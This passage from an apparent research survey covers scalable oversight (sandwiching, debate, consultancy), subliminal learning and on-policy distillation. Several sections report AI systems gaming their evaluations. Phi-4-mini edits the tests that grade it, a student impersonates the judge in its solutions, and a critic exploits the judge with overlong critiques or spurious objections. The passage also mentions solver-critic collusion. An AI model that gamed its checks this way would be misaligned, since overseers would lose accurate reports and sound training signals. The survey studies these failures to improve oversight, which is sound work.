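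They also consider the case where the developer knows exactly what the evaluators can and can't see. The feedback is then sometimes enough to work out how good every outcome is, up to a constant that doesn't affect which outcome is best. In other realistic cases, several different sets of values fit the feedback equally well, and the developer can't tell which is right by collecting more of the same feedback.

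A later post, also titled *When Your AIs Deceive You*, names the study by Wen, Zhong and colleagues as the work most closely related to the theory. More recent experiments let students edit the tests that grade them. Gupta and Joshi describe one in which Phi-4-mini, a small model, cheated in 99.9% of its attempts by the end of training and solved only 1.2% of the problems.

Students can also learn to cheat from another model's answers. In a different experiment, six models first learned from worked examples, only 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two of the models began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. Removing the cheating examples beforehand prevented this, but the researchers could find them only because they could check the true result. An evaluator who sees only the final report would need another way to learn what the student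 did, such as a second AI model that argues against the student.

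## Does assistance help supervisors judge harder work?

Scalable oversight methods try to extend the supervisor's competence, so that a person or a weaker model can reliably label and reward work they could not judge alone. One such method uses a second AI model to argue against the student. If these methods succeed, developers have less need to filter labels or hope that the student generalizes from easy examples.

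### Scoring non-experts against experts

In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed sandwiching, the test design mentioned at the start. The name refers to the model's ability, which lies between that of the non-experts who supervise it and the experts who mark the result. Bowman and colleagues use medical advice as an example. A language model has been trained on far more medical research than any doctor has read, but also on a great deal of outdated research and uninformed social media posts. The non-experts must get it to give only sound advice, without asking a doctor or reading the medical literature. They must also decide for themselves when the model is reliable enough. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes sandwiching as measuring success by the gap between the results of non-expert and expert supervision.

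Bowman and colleagues ran the first experiment of this kind in November 2022, in a simplified form that used an answer key in place of the experts. People answered 100 questions from MMLU or 100 of the timed questions about long stories. They could chat freely with an AI assistant that often made mistakes.

| | MMLU | Stories, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
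| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Vote of four people with the model, weighted by confidence | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model did better than either the people or the model alone, because they found ways to check its claims. They asked for individual facts before asking for an answer, and restarted the conversation to see whether the model would repeat a claim. For the stories, they asked for quotations they could look up in the text.

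The participants also became overconfident. On MMLU, their average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, while their accuracy rose from 57% to 75%. They sometimes accepted plausible false claims because they knew too little to question them. The experiment was easier than real supervision in one respect, because participants learned the right answer after each question and could see which strategies worked. Bowman and colleagues didn't train a student on the resulting answers.

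The advantage may not last as models improve. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two follow-up studies in several subjects where the participants probably knew nothing that the model didn't. Neither found an overall advantage for the groups that received extra help. A non-expert who overrules a very accurate model will often be wrong.

### Debate and consultancy

In debate, two AI models argue for different answers in front of a judge. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used questions about little-known scientific and technological developments. One of them concerns US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s: did it restrict an existing market, or was it about exploratory research? The first answer is correct. A debate about it goes as follows:

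1. The judge picks an answer and gives a confidence score.
2. Two copies of a model each receive one of the answers to defend.
3. Both write an argument of up to 100 words, without seeing what the other is writing.
4. They do this twice more, each time after reading the debate so far.
5. The judge reads the whole debate and picks an answer again.

The debater with the wrong answer might describe research programmes in convincing detail. Its opponent can reply that Concorde was already carrying passengers. The judge may know nothing about aviation policy, but now only has to decide whether that claim is true.

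In consultancy, a single model, the consultant, argues for an answer, and the judge can ask it questions. In many experiments, researchers assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time. A judge who has never heard of Concorde won't know to ask about it if the consultant doesn't mention it.

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to train models, with the judge's verdict as the reward. They hoped that telling a convincing lie would be harder than refuting one. Most early experiments tested only whether debates helped judges.

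Debate worked best when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between strong models helped weaker judges in this situation. Debaters can quote the text, which gives the judge information they lack in a form they can understand. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, also tested maths, programming and logic, where the judge sees the whole problem but may not have the skill to solve it. On those tasks, debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy, and judges who saw a debate did not reliably do better than judges answering without help.

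Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, found that training models to win debates made judges more accurate on questions about long texts, but training models as consultants to persuade judges did not.

### Does debate give better reward labels?

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tests judges who see the full problem and must decide whether a stronger model's solution is right. Developers could use these verdicts as training rewards. In debate, a proposer writes a solution, and a critic says whether it agrees and why. Both may then argue further before the judge decides. In the paper's version of consultancy, the proposer defends its solution without a critic.

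The table includes maths results from a later post by the same researchers, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026). Each score is the average of two F1 scores, one for recognizing right solutions and one for recognizing wrong ones. If 60% of the solutions are right, a judge who approves everything is accurate 60% of the time but scores only 0.375.

| Task | Proposer and critic / judge | Solution alone | Consultancy | Solution and one critique | Full debate |
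|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5 122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss 120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5 35B / Qwen3 4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5 122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
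| Maths | gpt-oss 120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5 35B / Qwen3 4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Debate beat consultancy on five of the eight rows by more than chance would explain. But a developer doesn't have to let the student argue for its own solution, so the fairer comparison for training is with the solution alone. In maths, gpt-oss gained nothing from debate compared with seeing the solution alone (0.746 compared with 0.750), and the critic only undid the harm from a one-sided defence.

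Where debate helped, it did so mainly by stopping judges from approving wrong solutions. A single critique was enough, since judges in the original paper's successful pairings reached the same verdict with and without the later arguments 94% to 99% of the time.

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps under two conditions. The critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check what the critic says. The gpt-oss judge did not meet the second condition on programming problems. Without a critic, the judge did some checking in 67% to 82% of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed. With a critic, the judge did so in only 16% to 31% and mostly summarized the arguments.

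Even the successful judges may rely on the critic more than this suggests. On the programming problems, the 35B Qwen judge's recall, roughly the share of solutions it classified correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Harder problems probably explain part of the drop, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that judges are mostly "rubber stamping" the critic's opinion. If so, debate replaces the judge's competence with the critic's, and any systematic error in the critic would reach the student through the rewards.

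A researcher who commented on the post objected that this isn't really adversarial debate, because the critic is free to agree, and Elasky and colleagues accept this. Their critics had no incentive to mislead the judge, but a critic trained to win would have one.

### People and AI models as judges

Researchers often use a weak AI model as the judge because human judges are slow and expensive. Carro and colleagues tested whether human and AI judges respond to debate in the same way. They ran experiments with 507 people, about half of whom started with a false general belief about the topic, such as that supersonic aircraft have never existed. The table shows how often judges picked the right answer.

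| Judge | Help | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Groups of people, voting by confidence | Debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Before the debate, people's answers would have pushed a student towards the wrong answer, and afterwards they would have pushed it only slightly towards the right one. By the formula given at the start, a label that is right 57.6% of the time carries about 0.017 bits of information, while one from the confidence-weighted vote carries about 0.068, four times as much. Across the debate and group experiments, 61% of all answers after debate were right, compared with 74% of those given with at least 75% confidence. A developer could therefore get more accurate labels, but fewer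 of them, by discarding the less confident answers.

The results for AI judges were mixed, so the paper's title is a little too strong. GPT-5.2 improved significantly and Gemma got much worse, while the drop for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance. The larger models answered most of the questions correctly beforehand, which left less room for improvement.

Carro and colleagues tried to make the comparison fairer by instructing AI judges to hold a false belief. Debate then lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 13.1% to 8.1% but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 3.5% to 20.2%. The models may simply have been following the instruction, which is different from a person holding a mistaken belief. Still, their results differ so much that success with one AI judge is little evidence that debate would help another, or help people.

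### Training a student against a critic

Debate may help a judge at first but stop helping once the student has trained on the judge's verdicts. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback). The student, a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, trained on competition maths problems. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed fixed during training and could solve about two thirds of the problems itself.

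The student writes a solution to each problem and then a critique of that solution. The judge votes eight times on whether the final answer is right. If six votes favour the solution, the student gets a reward of 0.75 for the solution and 0.25 for the critique. The researchers used the true answers only to measure the results.

Without a critic, the student's accuracy rose to 72.6% and then fell while its rewards kept rising. The student learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent, and almost all its solutions contained them by 60% of the way through training. With a critic, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on true answers gave 77.3% accuracy.

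The critic therefore recovered about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's rewards alone and training on true answers. The usual PGR, which starts from the judge's own accuracy of 66.7%, is about 0.56 without a critic and 0.76 with one. The stability matters more than the extra two points, because a developer without true answers wouldn't know when to stop training and would probably end up well below 72.6%.

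But the critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early runs with no word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time. Limiting critiques to 50–150 words prevented this, though it could also stop the critic from explaining a subtle mistake. Telling the critic to be an "Honest Broker" who confirms correct solutions made no difference by the end of training, because the critic earned more reward by attacking every solution.

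In an article with the same title, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain why they can tolerate a dishonest critic. Developers keep only the solver's first answer and discard the rest of the debate, so the critic can argue its case regardless of the facts. This is reasonable as long as the judge still favours correct solutions. Discarding the debate offers no protection if the solver and critic cooperate to fool the judge, and Brown-Cohen and Kenton say that debate depends on both of them trying to win.

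The balance between student and critic is fragile. In another maths experiment that Kenton and colleagues discuss, the student's accuracy rose during debate training, but the critic increasingly fooled the judge with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues also weakened their own judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its responses to 50 words. A single critique then gave much less protection, but letting the student reply brought accuracy almost back to its level with the normal judge. Replies added nothing when the judge was stronger, which fits what Elasky and colleagues found.

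It is unclear whether the critic needs training. In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment studied this without training any models. They approximated reinforcement learning by generating many solutions to each question and selecting those the judge liked best. On programming problems, stronger selection raised the judge's approval but lowered accuracy. Adding an ordinary critique prevented this, and selecting the most damaging critiques brought no clear further benefit.

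Kenton and colleagues found the opposite. Critics that didn't train alongside the student worked no better than no critic. The difference may come from how long the student has to adapt. Arcadia Alignment selected from at most 20 solutions per question, while a student in a long training run can discover tricks that a fixed critic never learns to point out.

### Work that nobody can check

Researchers can tell whether debate helped in these experiments because the questions have known answers. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that many important research tasks have no known answers. They discuss plans to have AI models do the research that keeps later models safe. Some of that work is "fuzzy", meaning that it has no clear criteria for success, and human judgement of it can be systematically wrong.

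For example, a researcher might train a small model to deceive people and find a method that detects the deception. Experts could disagree about whether the method's success shows that a much more capable model isn't deceiving anyone, and nobody can safely find out by deploying the capable model and waiting. If developers use people's approval to train a model to do research, its remaining errors will mostly be ones that people don't notice. Adding a debate might correct those errors, or it might only make everyone more confident.

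The strongest argument for assistance is that a supervisor doesn't need to judge a whole task if it can be split into parts they can check. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) studies when this works. In one example, an organizer looks for conflicts in a conference schedule by picking requirements at random and checking each against the speaker and room records, instead of reading the whole schedule.

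Suppose there are 1,000 requirements and a bad schedule violates 100 of them. A random check finds a violation 10% of the time, and 29 checks miss them all only about 5% of the time. But if the organizer wrongly sees a violation in 2% of checks, a perfect schedule passes all 29 checks only 56% of the time. More checks catch more bad schedules but also reject more good ones. And if the bad schedule violates only one requirement, 29 checks will find it just 3% of the time.

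For some tasks, checking an answer takes far less work than producing it. Suppose a model claims that multiplying two large matrices, A and B, gives C. The supervisor can choose a random list r of zeros and ones and compare A(Br) with Cr. If C is wrong anywhere, the two results differ at least half the time, so five comparisons, each with a new random list, have at most a 1 in 32 chance of missing the error. Zhang and colleagues describe a case where five such checks reach the required reliability, but a person who spends the same effort on the full multiplication does not.

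The guarantee depends on knowing how likely each check is to expose an error, however cleverly the model has argued. Nobody can give that probability for a question such as whether an experiment on a small model is relevant to a large one. Splitting the question may also produce smaller questions that are just as hard to judge. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable. Presenting work in small pieces doesn't necessarily help either. When Kenton and colleagues made the student number its steps and keep each one short, the student peaked lower than in ordinary training and then exploited the judge even more severely.

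Bowkis and colleagues accept that splitting a task is useful when its parts are easier to judge than the whole, but they consider it an open question how often that is true of safety research. They also raise a problem that remains even if every part is judged correctly. Suppose ten tests each have a 50% chance of missing a dangerous model. If the tests are independent, all ten miss it about 0.1% of the time. But if there is a 20% chance that they share a false assumption that makes them all fail, the figure is about 20%. A supervisor who checks the tests one at a time could approve every one and still badly underestimate the danger. According to Bowkis and colleagues, existing scalable oversight methods don't deal with this problem satisfactorily.

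They suggest testing new methods on research completed after a model's training data ends, or on fuzzy tasks that experts can judge and non-experts can't. The second idea repeats sandwiching with harder tasks than multiple-choice questions. It could show whether assistance helps people combine related evidence, which none of the debate experiments here measured. The developer would still have to assume that the same assistance works on questions no expert can settle.

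## How does a teacher's signal change on unfamiliar inputs?

In distillation the teacher is usually stronger than the student, so its ability is less of a concern than when a weak supervisor judges a strong student. But even a strong teacher is competent only on the kinds of input it has learned to handle. The inputs used for distillation can be quite different, for example when the developer doesn't have the teacher's original training data or wants the teacher to score text the student wrote.

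### Teaching a classifier with noise

*Effectiveness of Arbitrary Transfer Sets for Data-free Knowledge Distillation* (Nayak, Mopuri and Chakraborty, 2020) tested how much a student can learn from a teacher's answers about unrelated images. The teachers were image classifiers, and the students learned to match the teachers' probabilities on random noise or on pictures from other datasets, without seeing true labels. The table shows how often the students then classified real images correctly.

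| Images used for distillation | Handwritten digits | 10 kinds of object | 100 kinds of object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 89.0% | 47.5% | 3.3% |
| Random noise, balanced | 95.8% | 67.4% | 18.2% |
| House numbers and other photos, balanced | 99.0% | 79.2% | 67.2% |
| The teacher's own training images | 99.3% | 81.8% | 69.7% |

A teacher sorts most noise images into a few classes, so an ordinary sample of noise reveals little about where the teacher draws the boundaries between the other classes. To balance the sample, Nayak and colleagues ran each image through the teacher and kept roughly equal numbers for each class.

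An image of noise contains no digit, so none of the teacher's answers about it can be right. The student can still learn from them because the teacher uses the same rule to turn noise and digits into probabilities, and distillation copies that rule. So a teacher's signal can be informative even on inputs where the teacher isn't competent. The third row is a weaker test than the first two, because house numbers contain digits and the other photos show many of the same kinds of object as the real images.

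### When the unfamiliar part of the rule is bad

A teacher can be accurate on familiar inputs and inaccurate on others. *When Data-Free Knowledge Distillation Meets Non-Transferable Teacher* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies an extreme case, in which teachers are trained to classify one kind of image correctly and to put every image of another kind into a single class. Such a teacher might classify photos of objects accurately but give the same answer for every image of a digit.

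Developers without the original data often train a generator to make images for distillation. They train it to produce images on which teacher and student disagree, so that the student always has something left to learn. Once the student has learned the useful behaviour, the largest disagreements are on images where the teacher's behaviour is misleading, so the generator produces more of those. In the experiments, students became less accurate on ordinary images and picked up the misleading behaviour.

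Hong and colleagues' remedy relies on these teachers' misleading answers being unusually hard to change. A tiny alteration to an ordinary image can flip the teacher's answer, but the images that get misleading answers lie far from any boundary between classes. The method distils only on images whose answers flip easily and trains the student to differ from the teacher on the rest. This difference between images results from the teacher's deliberate training, so the method may not detect an ordinary teacher's mistakes.

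An ordinary teacher can also be confused without doing much harm. *Beyond Dark Knowledge* (Medina, Honeine and colleagues, 2026) queried teachers on blends of two pictures, a kind of input they had never seen in training. For a blend of 60% cat and 40% dog, a consistent teacher would give 0.6 times its probabilities for the cat picture plus 0.4 times those for the dog picture. The real teachers departed from this so much that confusion dominated their signal. Their students still became more accurate and much less overconfident. But the students also trained on the true labels, blended in the same proportions, so these gains may not have come from the teachers.

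### Learning from meaningless outputs

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described a stranger effect, which they called subliminal learning. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, reran the simplest version of the experiment:

1. A network has ten outputs for the ten digits and some extra outputs with no meaning.
2. The teacher trains on labelled digits, using only the ten digit outputs.
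3. The student starts from the same random weights as the teacher did. It learns to match the teacher's extra outputs on random noise.

The student then classified 75.2% of digits correctly, although it had never seen a digit and its digit outputs had received no training. When the student started from different random weights, it scored 9.5%, about what guessing would give.

Li and colleagues explain this through the shared starting weights. In the simplest case, let d be the change that training made to the teacher's weights, and let the matrix J describe how small changes in the weights affect the extra outputs. The student's extra outputs then differ from the teacher's by about Jd. One step of training to reduce the squared difference changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJd, where η is the learning rate. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

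d · ηJᵀJd = η‖Jd‖²,

which is never negative. Matching the meaningless outputs therefore moves the student in the direction the teacher moved when it learned digits, or at worst sideways. If the two models start from different weights, the difference between them mostly reflects where they started, and closing it teaches the student nothing about digits.

This argument applies only to one small training step. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, found that the overlap stays weak but positive throughout training and helps cause subliminal learning.

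In the version for language models, a student trains on sequences of numbers written by a teacher that prefers cats. After this training, Li and colleagues' student, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, named the cat as its favourite animal in 91.1% of its answers, up from 3.1% before. After training on numbers from a teacher without the preference, the figure was 2.9%. According to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), shuffling the numbers destroys the effect.

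The effect is fragile in language models. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found it only with LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the model's weights. It disappeared when they trained all the weights, and usually when they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. In one case, a student trained on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt from training and 12.9% without it, compared with 8.9% before training.

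Subliminal learning is unlikely to matter much when teacher and student come from different model families. But it shows that a student can learn a lot from a teacher's outputs even when those outputs aren't informative about the task. The number sequences carried information about the teacher's favourite animal but none about any question with a right answer.

### Why student prefixes are unfamiliar

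In on-policy distillation the student writes the inputs itself, one token at a time. Let x be the question, y the student's answer, and y₍<ᵢ₎ the student prefix before token i. Training tries to reduce the reverse KL divergence between the student's distribution πₛ and the teacher's distribution πₜ:

KL(πₛ‖πₜ) = E Σᵢ [log πₛ(yᵢ | x, y₍<ᵢ₎) − log πₜ(yᵢ | x, y₍<ᵢ₎)].

E is the average over answers sampled from the student. Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?*, use a common form of the loss, which gives every token an advantage, as in reinforcement learning:

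Aᵢ = log [πₜ(yᵢ | x, y₍<ᵢ₎) / πₛ(yᵢ | x, y₍<ᵢ₎)],

L = −E [(1/|y|) Σᵢ Aᵢ · log πₛ(yᵢ | x, y₍<ᵢ₎)].

Here |y| is the number of tokens in the answer, and training treats each Aᵢ as a fixed number. Suppose the student gave a token a probability of 0.5. If the teacher gives it 0.8, the advantage is ln 1.6 ≈ 0.47, and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher gives it 0.1, the advantage is ln 0.2 ≈ −1.61, and training makes it less likely.

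This loss doesn't account for a token's effect on later tokens. Gui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Know When to Stop, Where to Restart*, explain that a fuller version would also credit each token with the scores of all later ones. But in the worst case, the variance of the fuller version's updates grows with the fourth power of the answer's length, compared with the square for the simpler loss. Doubling the length would multiply this worst-case variance by 16 instead of 4, so developers usually use the simpler loss.

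The usefulness of the training signal therefore depends on how good the teacher's next-token probabilities are after whatever the student has written. A teacher has had little training in continuing a weaker model's half-finished mistakes. If the student writes that 7 × 8 = 54 and keeps calculating, the teacher might favour a token that begins a correction, or one that follows correctly from 54, as in the ice cube example at the start.

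### Can the teacher finish the student's answer?

Zu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *O2PD*, had a teacher continue from student prefixes of different lengths. On 500 competition maths problems, the teacher (Qwen3-4B) scored 85.8% alone and the student (Qwen3-1.7B) 73.8%. The teacher reached the right answer less often as the student prefix got longer. When the student continued from the teacher's prefixes, the student's accuracy rose with prefix length.

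Some of the decline is inevitable. If the student has written the whole answer, the teacher's score must equal the student's 73.8%. The teacher could give an excellent signal on every next token and still fail to correct an answer that went wrong early.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation*, ran the same kind of test but separated the student's correct answers from its incorrect ones. As the prefix grew, the teacher's accuracy fell markedly on incorrect answers but stayed stable or improved on correct ones. The decline therefore seems to come from mistakes in the prefix, since length alone wasn't enough to cause it. The teacher was the student model with a reference solution in its prompt, so even having the solution didn't reliably let it recover from the student's early mistakes.

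In *Adaptive Supervised Anchoring for On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested a teacher that could see the solution. They measured how often its most likely next token matched the solution's next token. The match rate was 80.4% after correct prefixes and 6.5% after student prefixes. This drop exaggerates the loss of good advice, because a sensible token can fail to match. If the solution reads "The total is 12" and the student has written "We get", the sensible next token is "12", but only "is", the third word of the solution, counts as a match.

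To keep the positions aligned, Yang and colleagues also replaced tokens in correct prefixes with random ones. The match rate fell steadily as they replaced more tokens, reaching 3.8% when they had replaced all of them. This shows that the teacher is sensitive to bad prefixes in general, but random tokens look nothing like a student's mistakes, so the test doesn't measure how much a typical student error affects the teacher.

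Gui and colleagues studied multi-step tasks in which a model acts as a shop's customer service agent. They tracked the average log-probability that the teacher gave to the student's tokens in each turn. After adjusting for turn number, they found that in failed tasks this average stayed level until the student's first wrong action and then dropped. The drop was modest, about 0.3 standard deviations, and it doesn't necessarily mean that the teacher's signal was bad, because what the student does after a wrong action may deserve a low probability.

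### When the teacher contradicts the right answer

Ding and Zhang came closer to measuring the signal that enters the loss. For each of 500 maths questions, they took one correct and one incorrect answer from a 1.7-billion-parameter student and examined the advantages on the final-answer tokens. They counted a signal as wrong if it discouraged a correct answer or encouraged an incorrect one.

| Teacher | Correct answers discouraged | Incorrect answers encouraged | Wrong signals overall |
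|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 20.4% | 40.8% | 30.6% |
| Qwen3 30B | – | – | 34.7% |
| Qwen3 235B | 97.8% | 3.4% | 50.6% |

The largest teacher discouraged almost everything the student wrote, right or wrong, rather than preferring incorrect answers. J is the share of correct answers a judge accepts minus the share of incorrect answers it accepts. It was about 0.39 for the 4B teacher, 0.31 for the 30B teacher and −0.01 for the 235B teacher. Ding and Zhang suggest that the student's text is less familiar to a larger teacher, whose writing differs more from the student's.

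These figures are limited because they count the direction of a signal but ignore its size. If the student gives a correct answer a probability of 0.99 and the teacher gives it 0.98, the advantage is −0.01, which counts as a wrong signal but would hardly change the student. The figures also cover only the final answer, because the questions have no key showing which tokens in the reasoning should be encouraged. A teacher could give good signals for a thousand tokens and then accept a wrong result that follows from an earlier mistake.

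The second point may explain why the wrong signals did so little harm in training. With the 4B teacher, a student trained only on answers with wrong signals improved about as much as students trained only on the other answers or on all of them. The test apparently doesn't identify the answers on which the teacher's advice is bad overall.

A more radical explanation, from Ding and Zhang, is that the student barely needs the teacher. They replaced every advantage with −0.5 and trained only on the 20% of tokens to which the student had assigned the lowest probability. This worked about as well as using the real teacher. A refined version raised the student's score on the 2024 AIME from 13.4% to 48.9%, compared with 32.1% for ordinary on-policy distillation. But the untrained student already scored 46.6% with its built-in thinking mode on, so the training may mainly have restored its tendency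 to reason at length.

Results from Zu and colleagues suggest that the choice of teacher still matters. They distilled the same 1.7B student from two versions of Qwen3-4B, one of which had received further reinforcement learning. The student averaged 24.9% on seven maths benchmarks with the ordinary version and 45.3% with the further-trained one. Its answers also became almost four times as long with the better teacher, so length could account for some of this difference too. A fixed penalty is a useful control for claims that a teacher's scores taught a student something, just as random rewards are in reinforcement learning.

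### Working around unreliable advice

Besides training the teacher further on student prefixes, a developer can change where in an answer to collect the teacher's signal or how to use it. The simplest remedy is to train only on the first part of each answer, before the student has made many mistakes. Zhang, Yang and colleagues tested this in *Fast and Effective On-policy Distillation from Reasoning Prefixes* (2026), with Qwen3-8B as the teacher and two students that had only been pre-trained. The table shows accuracy on the 2024 AIME and on GPQA, a graduate-level science test unlike the training questions.

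| Tokens used from each answer | 8B student, AIME | 8B student, GPQA | 1.7B student, AIME | 1.7B student, GPQA | Compute, 8B student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 5.2% | 17.6% | 0.2% | 11.2% | – |
| First 256 | 30.8% | 35.5% | 4.8% | 1.0% | 2% |
| First 2,048 | 39.2% | 40.0% | 7.3% | 4.5% | 9% |
| A number that grows during training | 44.0% | 48.3% | 10.6% | 23.6% | 42% |
| All | 44.2% | 48.8% | 10.0% | 24.6% | 100% |

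For the larger student, the first 2,048 tokens gave most of the benefit with about a tenth of the compute. The smaller student did worse on science questions than before training, perhaps because it learned how to begin an answer but not how to finish it. Starting with short prefixes and lengthening them avoided this decline.

Zhang and colleagues also compared training on different parts of the answer. After 30 training steps, the 8B student scored 34.8% on AIME when it trained on the first 1,024 tokens and 16.0% when it trained on the next 1,024. The teacher and student disagree most near the beginning of an answer, so there is more to correct there, and the gap in scores doesn't by itself show that the teacher's advice gets worse. Training on all tokens gave 40.0%, so the later tokens still helped.

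Zu and colleagues' method uses the first 20% of each answer and adjusts the loss at each token according to overlap, the share of the teacher's 16 most likely next tokens that are also among the student's top 16. They criticise the usual reverse KL loss because its push on a token is proportional to the student's own probability for that token. If the teacher gives a high probability to a token that the student gives almost none, the student hardly changes. Their method therefore relies more on forward KL when overlap is low and more on reverse KL when it is high.

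| Student and teacher | Before training | Ordinary on-policy distillation | With early tokens and overlap gating | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B, Qwen3 4B | 23.4% | 24.9% | 26.8% | 36.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B, JustRL 1.5B | 30.9% | 34.7% | 39.5% | 44.4% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, Qwen3 4B with further reinforcement learning | 23.4% | 45.3% | 50.6% | 62.2% |

These scores are averages over the seven maths benchmarks, using each method's best checkpoint, so all the trained scores may be somewhat inflated. In the last row's setting, the researchers also tested each half of the method alone. Both helped, but the overlap rule contributed more than the restriction to early tokens. A good part of the improvement therefore came from using the teacher's signal better rather than from avoiding the places where it was unreliable.

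A fixed cut-off discards useful training signal when the student makes no mistakes, and Wang and colleagues' measurements suggest shortening only the incorrect answers. Their method does this but requires knowing which answers are correct. Gui and colleagues instead add up the teacher's average log-probabilities turn by turn and stop the attempt when the total falls below a threshold. They keep the turn that triggered the stop, since the teacher's low score for a wrong action is useful for training. They also save good beginnings so that the student can restart from them and practise the later turns. In the customer service tasks, this matched the results of ordinary on-policy distillation 3.7 times as fast. One weakness is that every turn's score is negative, so the total also falls during a long attempt with no mistakes.

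Prefix replay keeps the student's earlier mistakes out of the teacher's input. In *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay* (Liao, Dong and colleagues, 2026), the student takes over at some step of a recorded attempt by the teacher, writes only the next action, and receives the teacher's scores for it. Most of the training uses early steps, where the teacher's history is still close to what the student would have produced. Each attempt was at least four times as fast as in ordinary on-policy distillation, because the student never had to run a program or a search during training.

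Liao and colleagues prove that such training can fall short of the ideal if the student practises on situations it will rarely meet, or if the teacher gives a bad signal in the situations the student practises on. Student prefixes reduce the first problem, while teacher prefixes reduce the second. In their experiments, replay did better than ordinary on-policy distillation on maths when the teacher was much stronger than the student. The two methods did about equally well on search tasks, where the teacher handled the student's histories well. But replay gives the student no practice at recovering from its own mistakes, and that practice was the original reason for letting the student write the text.

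## Does adapting the teacher improve what the student learns?

A developer can adapt a teacher to unfamiliar inputs by continuing next-token training on text of that kind. The developer can also have the teacher attempt problems on those inputs and reward it for correct answers.

Fitting the teacher to new text brings its probabilities closer to the way that text is written. This needs no answer key, but the result can only be as good as the text. Training the teacher with rewards can make it better than the text it continues from, because the answer key supplies correct answers from outside the text. But the answer key also makes the results harder to interpret, because any improvement in the student may come from the teacher becoming more reliable on the new inputs or just from the extra training with correct answers.

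### Fitting the teacher to new text

*LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (Sreenivas, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2024) describes how NVIDIA made smaller versions of Mistral NeMo 12B and Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers pruned each model by removing the parts that seemed to matter least, then distilled the original model, as teacher, into the pruned version to restore its accuracy. The original training data was private, so they used their own dataset, on which the teachers gave poorer guidance.

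The researchers hypothesize that tokens occur with different frequencies in the two datasets. Suppose two continuations of a phrase are equally common in the new data, but the teacher gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 because of its old data. At each such point, a student that matches the teacher perfectly will predict the new text about 0.74 bits worse than a student that has learned the true frequencies. The error is systematic, so more data won't remove it. They didn't test this explanation separately, since their experiments only compare corrected teachers with uncorrected ones.

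Their remedy, teacher correction, trains the teacher on about 100 billion tokens of the new dataset, with a peak learning rate one fifth of the original. They call this lightweight, and it uses less than 1% of the 15 trillion tokens Llama 3.1 8B was originally trained on, but slightly more than the 94 billion they used to distil Llama's 4B students.

The 8B student made from Mistral NeMo learned clearly better from the corrected teacher. Correcting the teacher during distillation worked about as well as finishing the correction first, and it saves time, though not necessarily computing power.

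Correcting the Mistral NeMo teacher left its average score across nine benchmarks unchanged at 56.4, with four scores rising, four falling and one staying the same. The student therefore seems to have benefited because the teacher matched the data better, not because it was more capable.

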